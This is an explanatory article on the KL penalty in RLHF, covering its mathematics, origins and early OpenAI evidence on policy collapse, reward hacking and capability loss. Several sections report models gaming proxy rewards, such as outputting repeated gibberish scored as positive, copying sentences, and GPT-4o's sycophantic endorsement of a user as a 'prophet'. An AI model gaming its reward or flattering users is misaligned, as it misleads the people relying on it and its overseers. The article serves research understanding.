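# The KL penalty in RLHF and the three failures it is meant to prevent: policy collapse, reward hacking and loss of pre-training capabilities

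## The KL penalty and the three reasons given for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers train a second model on those judgments to score outputs, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model has drifted from the version that entered this stage of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most popular way of restraining the optimisation. Researchers give three reasons for using it. Without it, the model may collapse onto a few outputs, exploit errors in the scoring model, or lose abilities it had before.

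### How RLHF works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, which in reinforcement learning (RL) is called a policy and written π(y|x).

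Pretraining sets the model's initial probabilities. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some skill at tasks such as translation. It does not reliably learn to follow instructions, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure that made OpenAI's GPT-3 much better at following instructions. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, became the standard example of RLHF.

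The team hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x,y). For each pair in which a labeler preferred response y_w to response y_l, training minimises

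−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap between two scores thus stands for the odds of a preference. A gap of 1 predicts that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The predictions are far from perfect: in a cross-validation test, reward models matched the choices of labelers they had not trained on 69.6% of the time. (The labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some of this is noise that no model could remove.)

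The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The training is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from responses it has just produced. No person reads those responses before the update. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from responses by the supervised models. When RL begins, it is not known how well the reward model judges text unlike anything in those comparisons, and RL can easily move the policy towards such text.

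### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over samples from P, of the log-ratio of their probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[ P(y)/Q(y) ].

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before RL, gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy π gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

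KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats,

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so the two directions have separate names. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's samples and is the usual penalty in RLHF. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's samples. They differ most when one policy gives an output little or no probability and the other gives it much more. If the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy drops B altogether, reverse KL rises only to ln 2 (0.69 nats), while forward KL becomes infinite. If the reference policy instead gives B a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 2.76 nats and forward KL is 0.69 nats.

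Reverse KL therefore heavily penalizes a policy for producing text that the reference policy would almost never produce, but only fairly lightly for no longer producing something common. This suggests that the usual penalty might be better suited to keeping a model away from gibberish than to keeping its outputs varied. Reverse KL is also popular for a practical reason. The policy generates samples during RL anyway, so estimating reverse KL requires little computation beyond running the reference policy over the same text.

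### The penalised reward

With the penalty in place, training maximises the average of

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ].

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference policy. The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the reverse KL. It can have either sign for a single response, since the policy may give that response less probability than the reference policy does.

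Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and software can compute it piece by piece. Lambert sets out the steps: sample a response from the policy, run both models over it, read off the log-probability that each assigns to every token in it, and subtract. In InstructGPT the penalty applies at each token. The reward model's score arrives only once, at the end, because it judges the complete response. Here is an invented response of three tokens, with β = 0.1 and a score of 1.0 from the reward model:

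| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Reward at this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.69 | 0.07 + 1.00 |

The log-ratios sum to 0.41 nats, so the penalty lowers the score by 0.04 and the response's reward is 0.96. Some later algorithms put the penalty directly in the training loss instead of in the reward, but it still compares the same two models.

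The formula in this form comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that brought RLHF to large pretrained language models. They scaled the reward model so that its scores had variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, so β is the penalty per nat of drift, measured in standard deviations of reward. At β = 0.1, their setting for summarising news articles, ten nats of drift cancel a gain of one standard deviation in reward. At β = 0.03, their setting for summarising Reddit posts, it takes about 33 nats.

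A fixed β does not determine how far the policy drifts from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they set a target KL and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when the KL was below. For 24-token continuations of stories, the targets were 6 nats when labelers rewarded vivid description and 10 nats when they rewarded positive sentiment. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, and a typical whole continuation is about 22,000 times as probable.

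### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates RLHF for language models. In KL-control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises reward while a KL term keeps it close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL-control to small recurrent networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy to serve as the prior, and then used RL to train the network to follow rules of melodic composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They considered the rules an incomplete measure of a good melody. They therefore wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs and keep producing varied melodies.

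For comparison, they trained a network on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what each note would have if all 38 possible actions were equally likely. By this measure, the network retained little of the original knowledge of songs. All three versions that used the prior scored higher.

A second experiment in the same paper, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, ran into reward hacking. The network could exploit the reward by producing the one-atom molecule "N" over and over, or an endless chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues fixed this by adding penalties for such strings to the reward function, but the network still tended to produce simple, carbon-rich molecules, and average drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attributed this partly to the prior, under which carbon was already very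 likely. A penalty for leaving the reference policy therefore gives little protection against an exploit that the reference policy produces often.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, carried the method over to chatbots, which learned from recorded conversations with signs such as the user's sentiment as the reward. They also split the penalty into its two halves:

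−log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] = log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x).

The term log π_ref favours text that is likely under the pretrained model, which keeps the policy's output realistic. The term −log π, averaged over the policy's samples, is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Only the entropy term works against collapse, because with log π_ref alone the best policy would still put all its probability on the response with the highest total of the reward and the log π_ref term.

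Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers and give several purposes for the term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks it was also part of the task definition, since labelers judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty for coherence and topicality. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept two of these purposes, deterring the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and keeping its outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave just one, to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

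None of these later lists includes retaining earlier abilities, at least not by name. That goal goes back to *Sequence Tutor*, where it was central. When InstructGPT lost earlier abilities, the team turned to a remedy other than the KL penalty.

### Three different failures

Authors sometimes conflate the three failures. Lambert, for instance, uses "over-optimization" both for a drop in performance outside the training distribution and for models that output nonsense. But each failure can occur without the others, and preventing one does not necessarily prevent the rest.

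Policy collapse means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs, so that variety, and sometimes fluency, is lost. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this follows from the plain RL objective and needs no error in the reward. Take two responses that deserve scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and a scorer that rates both correctly. A policy that alternates between them earns 0.995 on average. A policy that always gives the better one earns 1.00, so maximising the reward pushes all the probability onto it. A better reward model would not help, and nor would more thorough exploration. (What the penalty does to this optimum is a matter of a short formula, which belongs with the mathematics of collapse.)

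Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to preserve the spread of a model's outputs, though they grant there is a case for wanting only the single best answer in tasks like translation or summarization. First, the probabilities of a model that still has a full distribution can indicate how uncertain it is. Second, some methods get better answers by drawing many samples, for example by solving a problem several times and taking the most common result, and this doesn't help if every sample is the same.

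Reward hacking is a gain in proxy reward that comes from errors in that reward, without a matching gain in what people want. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true objective gets worse. The problem lies in the reward, and the text itself may look fine. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model warmly endorsed the idea. Its reply was grammatical, on topic and specific to the user's message, so a check for repetition or broken language would not catch it. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

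Capability loss is a drop in performance on tasks that the model could do before RL. Papers on RLHF also call it forgetting or the alignment tax. While training InstructGPT with a KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues saw performance fall below GPT-3's on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a set of French-to-English translations. Labelers still clearly preferred the new models' responses to GPT-3's on the kind of prompt that customers sent, so the drop was not simply the result of the policy fooling its reward model.

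The loss showed up on prompts unlike those in the RL training set. More than 96% of the team's dataset was in English, and questions to be answered from a supplied text made up only 2.6% of the sample they categorised. Training computes the penalty only on responses to the RL prompts, so a change in how the model translates French adds nothing to the measured KL if no training prompt calls for French. The penalty may still help indirectly, since responses to RL prompts and to other prompts depend on the same weights, but the formula does not guarantee it. The team greatly reduced the losses, without lowering the labelers' ratings, by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text.

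### Training breakdown, and the limit inside PPO

Some papers also use "collapse" for a training breakdown, a sudden fall in a run's reward or test scores. This is nearly the opposite of policy collapse, in which the reward can be at its maximum, and it has different causes. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes such breakdowns in TMax, a recipe for training models to operate a computer terminal. Instabilities were absent in interactions of fewer than five turns and increased beyond ten. Lambert attributes the trouble in long tasks of this kind to drift between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the data, which can be out of date or run on software that computes slightly different probabilities. A small KL penalty made the breakdowns less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe leaves it out.

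PPO was also designed to limit drift from the policy that generated the data, and this limit is easily confused with the KL penalty. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to get more out of each batch of samples by taking several gradient steps on it. Doing this naively often produced destructively large updates. PPO therefore uses the ratio of a token's probability (or, in their robotics tasks, an action's) under the current policy to its probability under π_old, the policy that produced the batch. Once that ratio has moved beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the reward favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. This method, called clipping, averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Training with no limit scored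 −0.39. They also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty between successive policies, which scored 0.74 at its best setting.

After each batch, the current policy becomes the new π_old, and the range is reset around it. PPO therefore restricts how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves from the starting policy in total. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and gains a factor of 1.2 per batch, it stays within the range every time, yet its probability after 20 batches is 0.38. A penalty towards a fixed reference policy would include the whole change, which is a log-ratio of 3.6 nats for that token.

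Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective. In that sense, a recipe with β = 0 can still contain a KL penalty, but this penalty applies between successive policies and doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

RLHF as Ziegler and colleagues set it up uses both PPO's clipping and a KL penalty towards the reference policy. How much clipping contributes depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take only one. The current policy and π_old are then identical when the step is taken, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect, which leaves only the KL penalty to restrain the policy. Other runs take more steps. The open Tülu 3 recipe used four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion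 parameters, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

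## What early training runs judged by people showed

Most of the early evidence for the KL penalty comes from three OpenAI projects between 2019 and 2022. Paid labelers compared the outputs of models trained to continue stories, write summaries and follow instructions. OpenAI ran the projects to show that RLHF works, and their evidence about the penalty comes from side experiments, samples printed in the papers and a few runs at different values of β.

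### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to extend excerpts from novels by 24 tokens. In one test, they replaced the labelers with a classifier trained to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews. They then trained a policy with no KL penalty, using the classifier's log-odds of "positive" as the reward.

The policy gave the same answer to everything: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The paper prints two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are identical. The average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of "positive" under the classifier. Policy collapse and reward hacking appeared together, because training had concentrated nearly all of the policy's probability on a string that the classifier scored wrongly.

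The team also trained a policy with only an entropy bonus, the half of the KL penalty that rewards variety. The bonus had a target of 30 nats, presumably for a whole continuation, or 1.25 nats per token. That is about as much variety as an even choice among three or four tokens. The outputs now differed from one another, but they made no sense. They repeated the same few fragments in different orders, such as "instantly", "Liam" and "Love this ride", and again scored about 8. Keeping the text readable also required the half of the penalty that refers to the original model.

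For the runs with real labelers, the team let its controller adjust β to hold the KL near the target. The controller could double β in about 35 steps, and a run had about 2,000 batches, so if the policy found an easy way to raise its reward, the penalty for drifting would soon become much larger. The controller limits how far the policy drifts, but not which behaviors change along the way.

These policies wrote fluent text. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred their continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the description task. The sentiment policy, trained with a KL target of 10 nats, still showed signs of narrowing. Seven of its nine randomly sampled continuations mention a smile or someone smiling, while none of the original model's nine do. Nine is a very small sample, and the labelers had asked for happy text, so the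 reward explains some of the smiling.

Short training may also have protected these runs by ending before the policy had found all the reward that the penalty allowed. The team used a smaller version of GPT-2 to estimate the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given KL. After 2 million continuations, the length of the main runs, PPO's reward was still well below that maximum, and longer training closed most of the gap.

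Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off some of their comparisons because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. Results from the summarisation task described below suggest that this variation was large. A policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. One run per setting is enough to show that a policy without any penalty can produce gibberish, but not to show whether one moderate value of β is better than another.

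### Two bad results with the penalty in place

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty with a fixed β when they trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But the policy was mostly copying, with whole sentences taken from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% of the time for articles. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labelers preferred copied sentences because the team had asked them only to ensure accuracy, so the models learned to copy.

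Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying policy's accurate, compared with 6 and 6 of GPT-2's before fine-tuning. But they had wanted more than accurate extracts. They suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices had trained it. The reward model may have imitated the labelers quite well. The researchers thought the error lay in the labelers' judgments, so a comparison by those labelers could not expose it.

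Work by Stiennon and colleagues a year later partly supports the labelers' judgments. Stiennon's labelers, whom the researchers trained and monitored more closely, also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where the preference was strong and found it reasonable: 13 of the human summaries left out a key point, and 10 included information that was not in the article. (These summaries were bullet points from news sites, written for people who could see the headline.) The two groups of labelers disagreed about Reddit posts. Ziegler's labelers had preferred the opening sentences of a post to the human summary 97% of the time, whereas simple extracts did poorly with Stiennon's labelers on a filtered version of the same data. A policy trained on one group's preferences would probably have produced summaries that the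 other group disliked.

The penalty failed to prevent copying, which is not surprising because language models readily repeat text from the prompt, and GPT-2 did some copying before RL. Once a summary begins with the first words of a sentence from the article, the rest of that sentence is probably quite likely under the reference policy, so completing it adds few nats to the KL divergence. The news summariser had the stronger penalty of the two (β = 0.1 against 0.03) and still copied more, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

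The starting model made a much bigger difference. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on human-written summaries before applying RL, copying of whole sentences fell to 6% for posts and 30% for articles. But these summaries were worse in other respects. Only 11 of 30 were accurate for posts and 20 of 30 for articles, and labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries for 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

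The second bad result came from a bug. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was to train the policy on

−r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ].

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the lowest possible score from the reward model while keeping its output close to natural language. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced only that kind of text, even when the excerpt was harmless. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

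Here the penalty worked as intended and kept the text fluent, which made the result worse. Gibberish is useless but fairly harmless, whereas this policy produced what Ziegler and colleagues called "maximally bad output". A policy kept close to a model of human writing can still behave badly, because human writing includes plenty of text that nobody would want from the model.

### Summaries optimised too far

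Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted continued gains. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

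Halving β multiplied the drift by five. Policies trained against this reward model ended 3.8 nats from the reference policy with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05. The paper also includes samples from a policy that reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, the longest the task allowed, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy.

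For one post, by a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight printed summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, an insult and a plea for help with the word "pls". The phrasing hardly varies, but each summary still conveys the rough gist of its post, so this is a partial collapse compared with the sentiment policy that had no penalty.

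The pleas for help may come from a bias the team measured in its reward models. It tested them on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored human-written summaries higher about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The question would have suited most of the training data, since more than half of the posts came from a relationships forum. A slight bias like this matters little when the reward model compares ordinary summaries, but strong optimisation can make a policy add such questions routinely.

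The team's final policies used β = 0.05 and ended 18 nats from the reference policy at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Besides setting β, the team guarded against overoptimisation by adding to the reward model's training data. For the overoptimisation test, it had trained the reward model on summaries from only one RL policy, 1.8 nats from its reference policy, along with summaries from supervised models and some mildly optimised samples. Before the final runs, it added thousands of comparisons of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so labelers had already judged many summaries at around 18 nats. The new comparisons therefore contributed to the final result, but the experiments do not separate their effect from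 that of β.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of the damage done by optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from that model is log N − (N−1)/N, or 5.2 nats for N = 512. At the same average reward, labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good, yet the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Some of PPO's drift therefore neither raised the reward nor did visible harm. The damage also depended on what was optimised. When the team used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

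Half of the penalty favours text that is likely under the reference policy, and labelers' choices show whether people prefer such text too. Between two summaries from the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, labelers chose the one that this model considered more probable 54% of the time. Between two summaries from the RL policy, which had moved about 14 nats from the reference policy, they did so only 47% of the time. So at that distance, people judged summaries more typical of the reference policy to be no better on average than less typical ones. Length explains some of this, since longer summaries have lower probability and labelers slightly preferred them. The penalty can still keep the policy away from nonsense at this distance, but it doesn't help to choose among sensible summaries.

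Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with openly available Pythia models. They reproduced the finding that quality rises with model size, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This gives some assurance that the gains from RLHF were not due to chance. They also listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered for the reproduction, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting a run's success to any one of them, including β.

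### Human ratings at different values of β

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues varied β and asked labelers to rate the responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and best around 0.01 to 0.02, and the team used 0.02.

The high end is easy to explain. At β = 2, a single nat of drift cancels a two-point gain in the reward model's score, which is a large one, so the policy can hardly afford to change. At β = 0.02 the same gain pays for 100 nats. (These values don't carry over to other projects, whose reward models may have a different scale.)

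Responses were rated poorly at β = 0 even though these runs also included updates on ordinary pretraining text, which should have helped the model keep writing normal English even without the penalty. The most likely explanation is overoptimisation of the reward model, which the team used the penalty to prevent, but a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't show whether a response exploits the reward model or is merely repetitive.

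As in the earlier projects, most of the ratings for InstructGPT came from the people whose preferences had trained the reward model. To check whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. This group preferred the main InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the models had not just learned the quirks of particular individuals. The check is less useful for detecting a shortcut that most labelers share, as the preference for copied sentences may have been, because new labelers from the same companies would probably take it too.

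### Lost abilities and updates on pretraining text

The InstructGPT project also provided the main early evidence on capability loss. The next table gives scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

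| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With the KL penalty alone, the model lost about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Not all losses came from RL. When the prompt had no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the supervised model only 15.8, while RL with the penalty lowered the score a little further, to 13.1. A penalty that measures drift from a supervised model can't restore what supervised fine-tuning has already removed. (The comparison is approximate, because the RL runs started from a slightly different supervised model, trained for fewer passes and with some pretraining text.)

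Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the penalty was too weak or measured drift from the wrong model. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, they used the original GPT-3 model as the reference policy, turned off the pretraining updates and raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell significantly. Results were similar when they used the supervised model as the reference policy.

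The remedy that worked better is called PPO-ptx. It adds a term to the objective, so that training maximises

E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ],

where the first average is over the RL prompts and the policy's responses, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The second term is the ordinary pretraining objective, with γ = 27.8 setting its weight. For each batch, the software computes one gradient for RL and one for the pretraining text and adds them together. The team used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode.

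The added term, −E[log π(z)], is the forward KL divergence of the pretraining data from the policy, plus a constant that training cannot change. It therefore penalises the policy for giving low probability to anything common in those data, including French sentences and passages followed by questions. The usual penalty hardly covers such text, which probably explains why a moderate γ could recover losses that a hundredfold increase in β could not.

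PPO-ptx brought the largest model back to GPT-3's level on SQuAD and above it on HellaSwag, but DROP and translation scores remained somewhat lower. Training also took twice as long, and the smallest model lost the improvement in truthfulness that RL had produced. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31% of GPT-3's answers at that size were true, compared with 55% after RL with only the KL penalty and 30% after RL with pretraining updates. When the team trained the smallest model with these updates for twice as long, using three random seeds, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but still drifted slightly below.

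The pretraining updates also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Without them, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

Another developer came to a more favourable view of the penalty in 2023, while training Chinese and English chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its researchers found that a KL penalty with β = 0.04 was strong enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests outside code and mathematics, including reading comprehension, where InstructGPT's scores had fallen so much. They too added pretraining updates, but found the weight hard to tune, because a large one interfered with learning from the reward and a small one did little to reduce the tax.

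They sensibly limited this finding to their reward model. A reward model that seldom rewards large changes in behaviour puts less pressure on the policy to drift, so even a weak penalty might look sufficient. The two projects also used different base models, prompts and reward scales, any of which could explain the disagreement. Later experiments on forgetting hold more of these factors fixed.

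## What the mathematics says about collapse

The training objective is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can write down the policy that maximises it and see how varied that policy is. This can show whether a policy's narrow outputs come from the objective itself or from a run that failed to maximise it. Labelers' ratings can't distinguish the two, because they only measure how a particular run turned out.

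Korbak and colleagues showed that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, even when the reward is perfect. If several outputs tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same expected reward. Ties are normal in RL with verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to everything else. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that repeats one correct answer then scores as well as a policy that uses them all. In that case the objective neither favours collapse nor prevents it.

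### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, penalised training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

To solve this, define a new distribution that reweights the reference policy by the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z.

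Put this expression for r(y) into J(π). The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*, even when training is restricted to a limited set of policies.

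Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 50% chance of being offensive loses half its weight relative to one that is certainly inoffensive. They argue that this Bayesian reading explains why training with the penalty can keep the original model's fluency and diversity.

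The analogy is weaker at the small values of β that developers use. At β = 0.1, the text with an even chance of offending keeps 0.5¹⁰ of its weight, or about a thousandth. That is the chance that ten independent judges would all pass it, but the formula counts one judgment ten times. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it counts each reward fifty times.

### A guarantee and two examples

Since exp(r(y)/β) is always positive, π* gives some probability to every output that the reference policy allows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes from this property that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

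That conclusion is too strong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees only that no output's probability falls by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³⁴ at β = 0.001, and an output that has become 10⁴³⁴ times rarer will never appear. Nonzero probabilities also don't show that a policy has avoided collapse. Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so even a policy that has collapsed for all practical purposes gives every output some probability.

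Comparing two outputs is more informative. Z cancels, and the odds are

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β ).

For example, a prompt might have two correct answers, A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and a reward of 1 each. Wrong answers have the remaining probability of 0.90 and a reward of 0. The optimal policy weights each answer by its reference probability times exp(reward/β). At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026, so the weights are about 1,982 for A, 220 for B and 0.9 for wrong answers. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0004. Wrong answers become very unlikely, but A is still nine times as likely as B, and no value of β changes that ratio because the two rewards are equal.

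Suppose two outputs are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The best policy favors the first by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. As a rule of thumb, the best policy keeps its variety among outputs whose rewards are within a few multiples of β of one another.

That is a narrow band for a reward model. In the usual training setup, a gap of 0.1 between two scores corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring response. At β = 0.02, the same gap makes the policy 148 times as likely to produce that response as the other, if the reference policy gave both the same probability.

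At β = 1 the odds would match the labelers' split only if the reference policy favored neither option. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the case where it does favor one. If the reference policy gives two opinions 99% and 1%, and labelers are evenly divided, the rewards are equal, so the best penalised policy keeps the 99 to 1 split even though half of the labelers hold the rarer opinion. The paper calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and shows that it persists under any f-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL.

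### Does the objective specify collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the best policy puts most of its probability on one kind of output in two situations: when rewards are unequal and β is small, and when rewards are equal but the reference policy strongly favours one kind of output. In their view, collapse can therefore result from solving the problem correctly, even with unlimited computation. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of the higher-reward output.

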